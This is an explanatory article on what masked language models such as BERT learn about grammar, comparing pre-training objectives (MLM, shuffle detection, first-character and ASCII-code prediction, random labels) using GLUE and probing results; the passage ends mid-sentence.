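# What masked language models learn about language: the roles of training objective, data and scale

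## What does a masked language model learn from, and how is its knowledge of language tested?

A masked language model is a neural network that learns by filling in blanks. A program hides some of the words in a text, the network predicts them from the words on both sides, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the right words more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the hidden words are the answers. The best-known model of this kind is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) developed at Google. It achieved what were then the best reported results on eleven language tasks, including answering questions about a passage and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

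Networks trained this way carry a good deal of information about grammar and meaning. The blank-filling task may explain some of this, but the billions of words of training text, the network design or the days of computation could each account for part of it, perhaps most. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing the prediction task, damaging or replacing the text, and varying the amounts of text and computation.

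### From text to vectors

Before a language model can process a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of some 250 studies, gives the example "This is preposterous!", which might be split into six tokens: "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and the exclamation mark.

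The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers learned in training (768 in the smaller version of BERT), and adds information about the token's position. The vectors pass through a stack of Transformer layers, twelve in the smaller BERT. Each layer contains a self-attention network, which mixes some information from the other tokens' vectors into each token's vector. So "bank" in "the bank of the river" ends up with a different vector from "bank" in "the bank raised its rates", although both started from the same one.

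An encoder is a network of this sort in which each token's vector draws on context from both the left and the right. Most models behind chatbots instead use causal language modelling (CLM), in which the model predicts each token from only the tokens before it.

Masking lets a model learn to predict words from the context on both sides. Without it, each token could draw on its neighbours and they could draw on it, so after a couple of layers a word's identity would be available at its own position, and predicting it would be trivial.

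Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model is trained on a prediction task using a large body of unlabelled text. The pre-training objective is this task together with its loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. In fine-tuning, the pre-trained model is trained further on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Pre-training takes far more computation: it took four days on 16 of Google's TPU chips for the smaller BERT, while Devlin and colleagues say each of their fine-tuning results takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU.

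### The masking recipe

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, write the objective of masked language modelling (MLM) in a form close to this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \log p_{\theta}(x_i \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the original sequence of tokens, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of positions chosen for prediction, $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sequence after the program has altered those positions, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the original token $x_i$. Only the positions in $\mathcal{M}$ contribute to the loss, which is zero if the model gives the original token a probability of 1 at every one of them and grows as that probability shrinks.

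BERT's training procedure chooses 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a blank, and 10% with a random token from the vocabulary. It leaves the remaining 10% unchanged.

Devlin and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "my dog is hairy", where the program has picked the fourth token. Eight times in ten, the model receives "my dog is" followed by a blank. One time in ten it receives "my dog is apple", and one time in ten it receives the original sentence. The target is "hairy" in every case. If the model gives "hairy" a probability of 0.02, the loss on this sentence is −log 0.02, or about 3.9. If later training raises the probability to 0.2, the loss falls to about 1.6. In a full-length BERT input of 512 tokens, the same procedure picks about 77 positions, replacing about 61 with blanks and about 8 with random tokens.

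The 10% shares are included because the mask token never appears in fine-tuning. A model that had learned to compute useful vectors only at masked positions would be poorly prepared for ordinary text. With the mixed recipe, the model cannot distinguish the genuine visible tokens from those it will have to predict, so it has to maintain a usable vector for all of them. However, only 15% of positions provide a training signal at each step, and Devlin and colleagues found that BERT's training converged slightly more slowly than left-to-right training.

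BERT was also trained on next sentence prediction, in which the model judged whether two stretches of text were adjacent in the source. In *RoBERTa*, a careful re-run of BERT's training, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) dropped this objective and found that scores on downstream tasks were as good or slightly better. Most later work on what the training objective contributes has therefore studied only the prediction of masked tokens.

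### The cloze test and the assumption behind it

The idea of learning from blanks has a source outside computing, the "cloze procedure", which Wilson Taylor proposed in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. A tester deletes words from the text, has people guess them, and counts the correct guesses. The name comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the tendency to see an incomplete shape as whole. Matuschak stresses in notes on Taylor's paper that the deletions were meant to be random, unlike those in the familiar school exercise, where a teacher picks the words. BERT's masking is also random, so many of its blanks fall on words like "the" or on punctuation marks, and the amount of grammar needed to fill a blank varies a great deal.

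Filling some blanks requires knowledge of syntax. A reader who completes "The girl who had three dogs ___ outside" with "plays" rather than "play" has matched the verb to "girl", not to the closer noun, "dogs". Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn about...*, state the premise that many researchers took from such cases: people need syntax and other knowledge of language to guess missing words, so training a model to do the same should lead it to encode that knowledge.

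That is a reasonable guess, but it needs evidence from networks, because people's use of grammar in the cloze test doesn't rule out two other possibilities. A network might fill many blanks correctly using only statistics about which words tend to occur near each other. It might also learn subject-verb agreement from a quite different task, one that no person could do by knowing grammar.

Alajrami and Aletras make the premise testable by comparing two kinds of pre-training objective. They call an objective linguistically motivated if a person could infer the answers from the sentence, as when predicting a missing word. The other objectives use labels that a person would find hard or impossible to connect with the input. If the premise holds, models pre-trained with linguistically motivated objectives should know more about language, other things being equal.

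### The other things that have to be equal

Two models with the same training objective can differ in the content of their training text, such as encyclopaedia articles, novels or film subtitles, and in the amount of distinct text. They can also differ in the number of tokens processed during training, which counts repeated text every time it is used. Model size, usually stated as the number of weights or parameters, can vary too (110 million in the smaller BERT, 340 million in the larger). Finally, the models can differ in architecture, the way the network is wired, including whether attention runs in both directions.

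Published comparisons tend to vary the training objective, data and scale all at once. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as GPT, a left-to-right model from OpenAI, to compare the two. But GPT had trained on 800 million words of books, and BERT trained on those books plus 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. Both models trained for the same number of steps, or weight updates, but BERT's nominal batches, the portions of text processed at each step, were four times as large. Devlin and colleagues ran further experiments to isolate the effect of the objective, but the headline scores reflect all of these differences.

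Liu and colleagues kept BERT's masking objective and, apart from a larger vocabulary, its architecture, but trained the model for longer on more text. It outperformed newer models with supposedly better objectives. They wrote that this result raises questions about how much architecture and objective matter compared with "more mundane details like dataset size and training time".

Dataset size and training time are themselves easy to run together. The number of tokens seen follows from the training settings alone:

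tokens seen = sequences per batch × tokens per sequence × training steps

The number of tokens processed in training does not depend on how much distinct text there is. Liu and colleagues used batches of about 8,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. Over 100,000 steps, that comes to 8,000 × 512 × 100,000, or about 410 billion tokens. Three of their training runs show that the number of tokens processed and the amount of distinct text can vary independently. The last column estimates the number of passes over the text, taking the 16 GB of books and Wikipedia as 3.3 billion words and counting each word as one token. Words often split into several tokens, so the true number of passes is somewhat lower.

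| Distinct text | Training steps | Tokens seen | Approximate passes over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | 100,000 | 410 billion | 120 |
| 160 GB | 100,000 | 410 billion | 12 |
| 160 GB | 500,000 | 2 trillion | 60 |

From the first row to the second, the amount of distinct text grows tenfold while the number of tokens seen stays the same. From the second to the third, the model sees more tokens drawn from the same text. The first comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the amount of text, because the added text came from news sites, other web pages and story-like writing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they increased the amount and variety of text at once.

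Published figures for the number of tokens seen in training may also be inaccurate. Devlin and colleagues report that BERT trained on 256 sequences of 512 tokens for a million steps, which comes to 131 billion tokens, or about 40 passes over their text. But they also report using sequences of only 128 tokens for the first 90% of the steps to save time, which reduces the total to about 43 billion tokens, or 13 passes.

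BabyLM, a yearly challenge to train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters, limits both the size of the corpus and the total exposure, which counts repeats. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets the main track's limits at a corpus of 100 million words and an exposure of a billion words, which usually means ten passes through the corpus. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report on an entry in the smaller track, explains that a model that goes through a thousand-word article ten times has used one article but has had ten thousand words of exposure.

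### Three ways to test

Researchers mostly use three kinds of test to find out what a pre-trained model knows about language. The tests differ in how much further training the model gets before it is scored.

Fine-tuning tests allow the most additional training. The usual set is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), nine collections of English examples that researchers use to train and then score a model, one task at a time. In the largest, MNLI, the model reads a pair of sentences and classifies whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the correct label for "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and "The stage is empty" is contradiction. To fine-tune BERT on this task, researchers add a small classifier that takes the model's vector for a special token at the start of the input and outputs one of the three labels. For the smaller BERT,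 the classifier adds only 3 × 768 weights, but training on the 392,000 examples also adjusts all 110 million existing ones. Another GLUE task, CoLA, tests grammar more directly by having the model classify single sentences as acceptable or unacceptable English. Papers commonly report an average over the tasks, often leaving out WNLI, a small collection with known faults.

To probe a pre-trained model, researchers freeze its weights, run sentences through it, and train a small separate classifier to predict one property of the input from the resulting vectors. In SubjNum, one of nine probing tasks that Alajrami and Aletras use, the property is whether the subject of the main clause is singular or plural. The classifier is trained on 100,000 sentences and tested on 10,000 new ones. A high score means that the vectors contain the information in a form the classifier can extract, but researchers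 dispute how much of the score is due to the classifier itself. An untrained baseline, obtained by probing the same architecture with random weights, gives a rough idea of how much of the score to subtract.

The third kind of test needs no further training. It uses minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one edit and of which only one is grammatical, such as "the boy eats" and "the boy eat". The simplest procedure with a masked model is to mask the verb and check whether the model gives "eats" a higher probability than "eat". The score is the share of pairs in which the grammatical version gets the higher probability, so a model that picks at random scores 50%. BLiMP, a widely used benchmark, consists of English minimal pairs. The method requires a model that assigns probabilities to words. An encoder pre-trained on an objective other than predicting words does not, which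 is one reason experiments that change the objective rely on GLUE and probes.

### Masked encoders in 2025 and 2026

The systems that most people now think of as AI generate text from left to right and are not masked models. Masked encoders have less visible uses, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues list the main ones as classifying texts, tagging names and other items in a text, finding the answer to a question in a given passage, and retrieving documents for search. Large causal models adapted into encoders now compete with them in these uses and have taken top results on a standard benchmark for text representations. Masked training still works well when text is scarce. In BabyLM's 2025 round, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), a masked model ranked first on language tasks in the track limited to 10 million words, and other strong entries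 combined masked and causal objectives.

Researchers began to question how much the choice of objective matters soon after BERT appeared. In *Which \*BERT?*, a survey of encoders, Xia, Wu and Van Durme (2020) wrote that predicting tokens was clearly important, but that it was less clear which version of the task was best, "or whether it even matters". In *Frustratingly Simple Pretraining Alternatives to Masked Language Modeling*, Yamaguchi, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2021) replaced BERT's objective with five simpler ones, at least one of which looks useless for learning a language. They left for future work the question of whether the data or the objective has more impact in pre-training.

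## What happened when the model had to predict character codes or random labels instead of words?

In their 2022 study, Alajrami and Aletras pre-trained the same network on the same text with five different objectives. They expected the linguistically motivated objectives to do better. They reasoned that if people find a task nearly impossible, the layers closest to the output would be less likely to learn anything meaningful about language from it, though the layers closest to the input might still learn which words tend to occur together.

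### Five prediction tasks

Two of the objectives are linguistically motivated. One is MLM. The other is Shuffled + Random (S+R), which Yamaguchi and colleagues had devised a year earlier. A program replaces 10% of the tokens in a sequence with tokens from elsewhere in it, and another 10% with random tokens from the vocabulary. The model then classifies every token as original, shuffled or random. In "I cooked family for my dinner", where two words have changed places, a person could find the misplaced words without much trouble. The loss is

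$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{S+R}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{\theta}(y_i \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}})$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $y_i$ is the correct label for token $i$. The sum covers all the tokens, so S+R provides a training signal at every position, while MLM provides one at only 15% of them. On the other hand, each S+R answer is a choice among three labels, and each MLM answer is a choice among tens of thousands of tokens.

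The remaining objectives mask tokens as MLM does but simplify what the model has to predict. In First Char, which also comes from Yamaguchi and colleagues, the model predicts only the first character of each masked token, so "cat" and "computer" have the same correct answer. There are 29 classes: the 26 letters, one class for digits, one for punctuation marks and one for anything else.

In the ASCII objective, the model predicts a number from 0 to 4. Computers store each character as a numeric code, and ASCII is the standard set of codes for English text. The label is the remainder after adding up the codes of a token's characters and dividing by 5:

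$$V = \Big(\sum_i \text{ascii}(\text{char}_i)\Big) \bmod 5$$

The codes for "cat" are 99, 97 and 116, which add up to 312, so the label is 2. For "dog" the sum is 314 and the label is 4. The code for a lower-case "s" is 115, a multiple of 5, so adding an "s" never changes the label. "Dog" and "dogs" both get 4, and the label of a regular noun is the same whether it is singular or plural.

In the Random objective, each masked token gets a random label from 0 to 4. Alajrami and Aletras assumed that a model could learn nothing meaningful about language from this objective. They do not specify whether a word keeps its label throughout training or gets a new one each time, which greatly affects what the model can learn.

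### The models and their training

Alajrami and Aletras trained a model with each objective at three sizes. BASE has twelve layers, like the smaller BERT, MEDIUM has eight and SMALL has four. Yamaguchi and colleagues, who used the same three designs, reported their sizes as 125 million, 51.5 million and 38.9 million parameters. Alajrami and Aletras trained their models on BookCorpus, a collection of novels, and English Wikipedia, which together contain 2.7 billion tokens.

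The BASE models trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 32 sequences, and the smaller ones for 250,000 steps on batches of 64. If those are the total batch sizes across the eight graphics processors, every model processed 16 million sequences. Yamaguchi and colleagues' version of this corpus, also 2.7 billion tokens, contained 8.1 million sequences. The models would therefore have made about two passes through the text, processing some 5 billion tokens, roughly an eighth of the lower estimate for the original BERT. The results therefore come from models that had processed much less text than the encoders people use.

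### Results after fine-tuning

The table gives the average GLUE score at each size. The last column has the BASE models' scores on CoLA, the acceptability task.

| Objective | GLUE, BASE | GLUE, MEDIUM | GLUE, SMALL | CoLA, BASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLM | 79.8 | 76.4 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| S+R | 79.8 | 75.7 | 72.5 | 55.8 |
| First Char | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 44.5 |
| ASCII | 75.2 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 42.0 |
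| Random | 56.4 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 15.1 |

A published BERT trained with MLM and next sentence prediction for 40 passes through its text scored 82.1. The model trained only to predict a five-way code came within seven points of that, and within 4.6 points of its MLM counterpart. The gap is much smaller than we would expect if pre-training worked because the model had to guess words.

The gap varies widely by task, though. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, ASCII trails MLM by 2.2 points at BASE. On CoLA it trails by 10.8, which accounts for more than a quarter of the difference between their averages. (The CoLA score is the correlation between the model's judgments and the correct ones, multiplied by 100, so zero means no correlation.) First Char also falls furthest behind on CoLA, by 8.3 points. The original hypothesis therefore has the most support on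 the task that tests grammar most directly.

### Why the large Random model did so badly

With the Random objective, BASE scored 56.4, below the smaller MEDIUM (69.3) and SMALL (68.1) models. With every other objective, larger models did better, so a meaningless task alone doesn't seem to explain BASE's low score.

The likely reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Alajrami and Aletras used a rate of 0.000005 for Random at BASE and 0.0001, twenty times as high, for Random at the two smaller sizes. They don't explain the choice. Researchers often lower the rate when training is unstable, so the higher rate might not have worked at BASE either. It is therefore unclear how much of the 23-point gap between MLM and Random at BASE comes from the labels and how much from the lower learning rate.

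Yamaguchi and colleagues' earlier experiments include a similar case. One of their objectives was to detect shuffled tokens, and at BASE they trained it with a fifth of the learning rate used at the smaller sizes. It scored 71.2 on GLUE at BASE and 77.8 at MEDIUM.

The learning rate also makes the other comparisons at BASE harder to interpret, because S+R, First Char and ASCII used half of MLM's rate. The comparison is cleaner at the smaller sizes, where MLM, First Char, ASCII and Random all used 0.0001. ASCII trails MLM by 3.5 points at MEDIUM and 4.3 at SMALL, which is close to the gap at BASE. Random trails MLM by 7.1 and 6.6 points at those sizes. Equal rates are not entirely fair, since each objective may have its own best rate, but it is more believable that random labels lower the score by about seven points than by 23.

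The BASE averages have small standard deviations, 0.3 or 0.4, but these measure only the variation across five fine-tuning runs of each model. Alajrami and Aletras do not mention pre-training any model more than once, so the figures leave out any variation that a different random start in pre-training would cause.

The results for S+R suggest that a gap of two or three points in these tables is a weak basis for ranking two objectives. Yamaguchi and colleagues found S+R ahead of MLM on GLUE at all three model sizes, with S+R scoring 78.2 at MEDIUM and 75.4 at SMALL. When Alajrami and Aletras later tested S+R at those two sizes, on the same sources of text, it scored 75.7 and 72.5, and MLM was ahead at both. One known difference is the training budget, though it may not be the whole explanation. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained every objective for five days, and at the two smaller sizes S+R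 processed the most text in that time. Alajrami and Aletras trained every objective for the same number of steps.

### What the nine probes test

Alajrami and Aletras also probed the models before any fine-tuning, using nine tasks from *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018). Conneau and colleagues took sentences of 5 to 28 words from BookCorpus and got the grammatical labels from an automatic parser. The pre-training data may therefore have included some of the test sentences, although this applies equally to all five objectives.

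SentLen requires no knowledge of language. The classifier predicts which of six ranges a sentence's length falls into.

Three tasks concern syntax. In TreeDepth, the classifier predicts the depth of the sentence's parse tree, from 5 to 12 levels. A long sentence can be shallow if it mostly strings phrases together. In TopConst, the classifier identifies the sequence of parts the sentence divides into at the highest level, choosing among the 19 most common sequences and "other". For example, "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared" divides into an adverb phrase, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. In BShift, the classifier decides whether two neighbouring words have changed places, as in "What you are doing out there?"

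Conneau and colleagues call the other five tasks semantic, though they concede that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary. In Tense, the classifier decides whether the main clause's verb is in the present or past tense. In SubjNum and ObjNum, it decides whether the main clause's subject or direct object, respectively, is singular or plural. For these three tasks, the target words in the test sentences are never targets in the training sentences, so the classifier can't succeed by memorising them.

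In SOMO ("semantic odd man out"), the classifier decides whether a noun or verb in the sentence has been replaced with another. One altered sentence reads "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the novel had "ploy". Conneau and colleagues chose replacements that form word pairs with their neighbours about as common as the original pairs, so that the classifier could not detect the change from pair frequencies. In CoordInv, the classifier decides whether two joined clauses are in their original order. One reversed sentence is "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories".

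### What the probes found

Alajrami and Aletras gave the classifier the vector of the special token at the start of the input. They tried every layer and reported the result from the best one. These are the BASE results, as percentages of correct answers. "Guessing" means always choosing the most common answer.

| Probe | Guessing | MLM | S+R | First Char | ASCII | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
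| SentLen | 20.0 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.9 | 95.0 |
| TreeDepth | 17.9 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 43.4 | 43.3 | 39.6 |
| TopConst | 5.0 | 76.9 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 71.4 |
| BShift | 50.0 | 86.5 | 91.3 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 68.9 |
| Tense | 50.0 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 72.1 |
| SubjNum | 50.0 | 87.4 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 74.3 |
| ObjNum | 50.0 | 83.8 | 84.5 | 86.4 | 84.7 | 70.3 |
| SOMO | 50.0 | 61.7 | 59.6 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 50.4 |
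| CoordInv | 50.0 | 65.5 | 69.2 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 63.3 |

As Alajrami and Aletras point out, a linguistically motivated objective comes first on six of the nine tasks, but S+R accounts for four of those six. MLM itself leads only on SOMO and on SentLen, which only requires counting words. ASCII does better than MLM on six of the nine tasks. Across all nine, MLM and First Char both average 76.4 and ASCII averages 76.1.

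Alajrami and Aletras misreport a score when illustrating how close the objectives are. They write that MLM achieves the best TopConst score, 83.6, against 81.4 for ASCII, but in their table 83.6 belongs to S+R and MLM has 76.9. Their layer-by-layer results agree with the table, so the error is in the text. The correct figures support their argument better, because the model that predicted character codes beat the one that predicted words by 4.5 points.

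ASCII has the highest SubjNum score, 89.1, although its labels don't distinguish "dog" from "dogs" or "eat" from "eats". They do distinguish "is" from "are". The SubjNum scores are too close together for their order to mean much, but a model can evidently learn vectors that reveal number without labels that mark it on regular nouns.

Some of these probes are easier than they sound. Conneau and colleagues averaged ready-made vectors for a sentence's words, which ignores word order, and trained the classifier on the result. The classifier scored 82.1 on SubjNum and 89.1 on Tense. In about three quarters of the SubjNum test sentences, the subject's number is also the most frequent number in the sentence, so a classifier can often get the answer without finding the subject.

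Averaged word vectors scored only 50.8 on BShift and 54.2 on SOMO, close to guessing. MLM has a clear lead over ASCII only on these two language probes, by 3.8 and 7.7 points. On SOMO, the ASCII model did no better than the averaged word vectors. CoordInv doesn't fit this pattern, since averaging fails there too (54.8) but ASCII still beats MLM by three points.

S+R's lead on BShift should count for less because the model was pre-trained entirely on labelling tokens that were out of place, which is very similar to the BShift task.

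The BASE results are evidence against the guess about layers. In the ASCII model, the last three layers have the three highest TopConst scores, between 81.0 and 81.4. The MLM model's score peaks at layer 8 and drops to 72.5 at the last layer. On SubjNum, the last layer scores 88.2 with ASCII and 82.3 with MLM. Perhaps the final layers of an MLM model specialize in choosing a particular word from the vocabulary and so retain less general information about the sentence.

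MLM's weak TopConst score may also have to do with the classifier using the start token's vector. The published BERT that Alajrami and Aletras include for reference scored 84.1 on TopConst and 78.7 on CoordInv. It had trained for longer, but it had also trained on next sentence prediction, which uses the start token's vector to judge the whole input. In MLM alone, the loss applies to the masked positions, so nothing directly trains the model to summarize the sentence in the start token's vector. The information that TopConst requires might be in other tokens' vectors.

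The smaller Random models did surprisingly well on the probes. At MEDIUM, Random had the highest ObjNum score of any objective, 85.7, and it scored 86.1 on Tense, compared with 72.1 at BASE. At SMALL, it beat MLM on TopConst, 75.8 to 73.1. These results make it even more likely that the learning rate caused the low scores at BASE. On SOMO, however, Random scored within about a point of chance at every size.

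### Do data and size matter more than the objective?

Alajrami and Aletras speculate that training data and model size could matter more than the objective. Their experiment supports this only in part.

Every model was trained on the same corpus, which makes the comparison of objectives fairer but means the experiment does not test the effect of data. A small difference between objectives does not show that another factor makes a large difference. Ranking the effects of data and objective would require varying both and comparing the changes in score.

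Going from SMALL to BASE with MLM, which more than triples the number of parameters, raises the GLUE average by 5.1 points. Switching from MLM to ASCII at BASE lowers it by about as much, 4.6 points. A BASE model trained to predict ASCII codes therefore scores about the same (75.2) as a SMALL model trained to predict words (74.7).

The probe results also leave it unclear whether model size or training objective matters more. Moving from SMALL to BASE raises MLM's score by 8.2 points on BShift and 5.8 on SOMO, while switching from MLM to ASCII lowers the score by 3.8 and 7.7 points, respectively. Size therefore has the larger effect on BShift, and the objective has the larger effect on SOMO. These figures probably overstate the effect of size slightly, because BASE's probe score is the best of twelve layers and SMALL's is the best of four.

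Even a consistent result would have been hard to generalise, because there is no natural common unit for comparing changes in size with changes in objective. Size might have looked more important if Alajrami and Aletras had included a model with a billion parameters, and the objective would have looked more important if they had treated the Random objective as the alternative to MLM.

They also suggest that the models mainly learn which words occur together, since such different objectives give similar probe scores. The BShift results fit this explanation poorly. Conneau and colleagues found that a classifier based on the frequencies of single words and neighbouring word pairs scored 63.8 on BShift. The ASCII model scored 82.7, so it had learned a good deal about word order that pair counts do not capture.

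The experiment supports the narrower but still surprising conclusion that, with the text and architecture fixed, a network can learn much of what GLUE and these probes measure without ever having to identify a missing word.

### Follow-up studies

Nobody appears to have repeated the five-way comparison in 2025 or 2026, but two later studies extend parts of it.

Yamaguchi, Ozaki and colleagues (2023) tested First Char again in *How does the task complexity of masked pretraining objectives affect downstream performance?*, using a larger version of the same corpus, with 4.9 billion tokens. Their MLM model averaged 80.8 on GLUE and their First Char model 78.2, a gap of 2.6 points, which is close to the 3.1 points in the 2022 study. The gap was again much larger on CoLA, where MLM scored 58.0 and First Char 50.0.

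Yamaguchi, Ozaki and colleagues also trained models to predict the first or last few characters of each masked token, from one character up to nine. Scores tended to rise with the number of possible answers, which grows with the number of characters. Models matched or beat MLM on at least one of the tasks with plenty of training examples only when they predicted four or more characters, or roughly 20,000 possible answers. None of them reached MLM's GLUE average. However, the simpler First Char objective needed 31% less computation than MLM. The researchers report that they pre-trained each model only once.

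The closest recent study is *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks* (Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras, 2026). It concerns causal rather than masked language models, and adds tasks to the usual objective instead of replacing it. A program turns ordinary text into 14 kinds of exercise, such as correcting typing errors, counting characters and putting sentences back in order. Some models trained on plain text alone and others on a mixture of text and exercises, all for 100 billion tokens.

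To test the models, they used the minimal pairs of BLiMP, partly to avoid the biases of probing. Unlike the 2022 study, this one varied the task, the amount of distinct text and the size of the model:

| Training material | 500 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, 100 billion distinct tokens | 78.6 | 79.0 |
| Plain text, 42 billion distinct tokens, repeated | 78.1 | 78.9 |
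| Text and exercises from the same 42 billion tokens | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Adding the exercises raised the score by 2.8 points for the smaller model and 2.3 for the larger. More than doubling the amount of distinct plain text raised it by 0.5 and 0.1 points, respectively. Doubling the model's size added less than a point in every case. Within this range, the training task mattered more than data or size, the opposite of what Alajrami and Aletras had guessed.

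This result depends heavily on the range tested, however, because scores on BLiMP were already levelling off after about 50 billion tokens, leaving little for more text to improve. The results also come from single training runs, and some of the differences are a fraction of a point. The exercises helped most on "islands", the parts of a sentence that a question word cannot refer into, as in the ungrammatical "What did you meet the man who wrote?" Scores there rose by 6.9 to 11.3 points. The exercises slightly lowered scores on agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "this dog" and "these dogs", where models trained on plain text already scored 93% or more.

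Yamaguchi and colleagues also trained models on a single kind of exercise each, for 25 billion tokens. Nine of the 14 kinds gave better BLiMP scores than plain text. But a model trained only to restore missing spaces scored up to 33 points lower than the plain-text model on the pairs that test word forms. That drop was far larger than any that ASCII codes caused in the 2022 study.

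## Why can an arbitrary label teach a model about grammar?

The ASCII code that the model is trained to predict is computed from the hidden word by a rule that has nothing to do with grammar. But grammar restricts which words can fill the gap, so the context carries some information about the code.

### From words to labels

Call the rule $f$. It turns the word "cat" into 2 under the ASCII objective and into "c" under First Char. If $c$ is the context and $y$ a label, the best possible prediction is

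$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_{w:\, f(w)=y} p(w \mid c)$$

The probability of code 2, for example, is the total probability of the words whose code is 2. The network has to learn which codes tend to go with which contexts, and these tendencies vary only because different contexts allow different words. It isn't given the rule that assigns the codes and doesn't have to add up character codes.

The loss on a hidden word $w$ in MLM splits exactly into two parts:

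$$-\log p(w \mid c) = -\log p(f(w) \mid c) \;-\; \log p(w \mid f(w), c)$$

The first term on the right is the loss on the label, and the second is the loss on picking the right word from those that share the label. An objective like ASCII or First Char keeps only the first term, so it is a weaker form of word prediction. On average, a clue in the context therefore can't give more information about the label than about the word, though it can easily give less.

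### A worked example

Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", and suppose that only four words can fill the gap.

| Hidden word | Number | Tense | ASCII code | First character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | singular | present | 0 | i |
| was | singular | past | 1 | w |
| are | plural | present | 2 | a |
| were | plural | past | 0 | w |

Suppose also that all four words are equally likely until the model has worked out something about the subject or the tense. The uncertainty about the word starts at 2 bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Once the model works out that the subject, "keys", is plural, only "are" and "were" remain, and the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1.

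The codes are less uncertain to begin with, because "is" and "were" share code 0. Code 0 has a probability of ½, and codes 1 and 2 have a probability of ¼ each, so the uncertainty is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. With a plural subject, the code is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the subject's number therefore reduces the uncertainty by half a bit.

That is half the reduction in loss from word prediction, but it pushes the weights in the same direction. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would predict codes 0 and 1, and its loss would be high whenever the hidden word was "are". To lower the loss, it has to match the verb to "keys", as it would in MLM.

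The saving also depends on what else the model has inferred. If earlier sentences have established the present tense, the choice is between "is" and "are", codes 0 and 2, and knowing the subject's number saves a full bit. The same is true of "was" and "were" in the past tense. With First Char, knowing the number also saves half a bit on average, but the saving is a full bit in the present tense and zero in the past, because "was" and "were" start with the same letter.

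Most English verbs teach a model less about number than "to be" does. In "The dogs ___ outside", the words "play" and "plays" have the same ASCII code and the same first letter, so working out the subject's number doesn't help the model predict the label under either objective. The training signal about number has to come from other words, several of which are very common. The ASCII codes are 1 and 0 for "has" and "have", 2 and 1 for "does" and "do", and 0 and 2 for "this" and "these".

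This may explain how the ASCII model got the best score on the probe for the subject's number although its labels never distinguish "key" from "keys". The coarse labels are used only as targets, so when "keys" is visible, the model still reads the whole token and has a separate vector for it. Encoding in that vector that "keys" is plural helps the model predict the codes of hidden words nearby, such as "are" and "these". The model can therefore learn a distinction that is missing from its labels through the visible word's effect on its neighbours.

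This argument applies to the best possible prediction, and training may fall well short of that. A five-way label carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, while a choice among 50,000 tokens can carry up to 15.6. Each ASCII label also covers about 10,000 unrelated tokens. Each example therefore gives the model the same kind of information as in MLM but less of it, and the signal for some distinctions may be too weak to learn from in a realistic amount of training.

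### Is the ASCII objective really non-linguistic?

Alajrami and Aletras class the ASCII objective as non-linguistic because a person would struggle to connect the label with the input. But a person who knew the rule could do the task fairly well by guessing that the masked word is "are", adding up 97, 114 and 101, and taking the remainder. The hard part for a person is doing the arithmetic, or not knowing that arithmetic is involved, and the network doesn't have to do it. The network's task is still a cloze test, except that different words can share the same label.

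So the name accurately describes how the task looks to people, but it is misleading about what the task rewards. The ASCII model's good scores are strong evidence that a model can learn grammar from an objective that makes no sense to a person, and without having to identify the hidden word. They are not evidence that a model can learn grammar from an objective that doesn't reward using it, because the ASCII objective does.

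The result is still surprising, because the argument above doesn't guarantee that 2.3 bits per masked token would be enough to come within five points of MLM on GLUE. Experiments are needed to measure how much making the labels less specific hurts performance.

### Simple objectives in five days of training

Yamaguchi, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2021) trained a model on each objective for five days. At BASE, S+R scored 79.2 on GLUE and MLM scored 77.6. A time limit favours objectives that need less compute, which may be why S+R beat MLM in this study but only tied with it at BASE in the 2022 study.

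S+R doesn't fit the formula for coarse labels, because its labels depend on whether the program has tampered with a token. It still requires something close to word prediction. For a visible word $w$, the relative probabilities of the three labels are roughly

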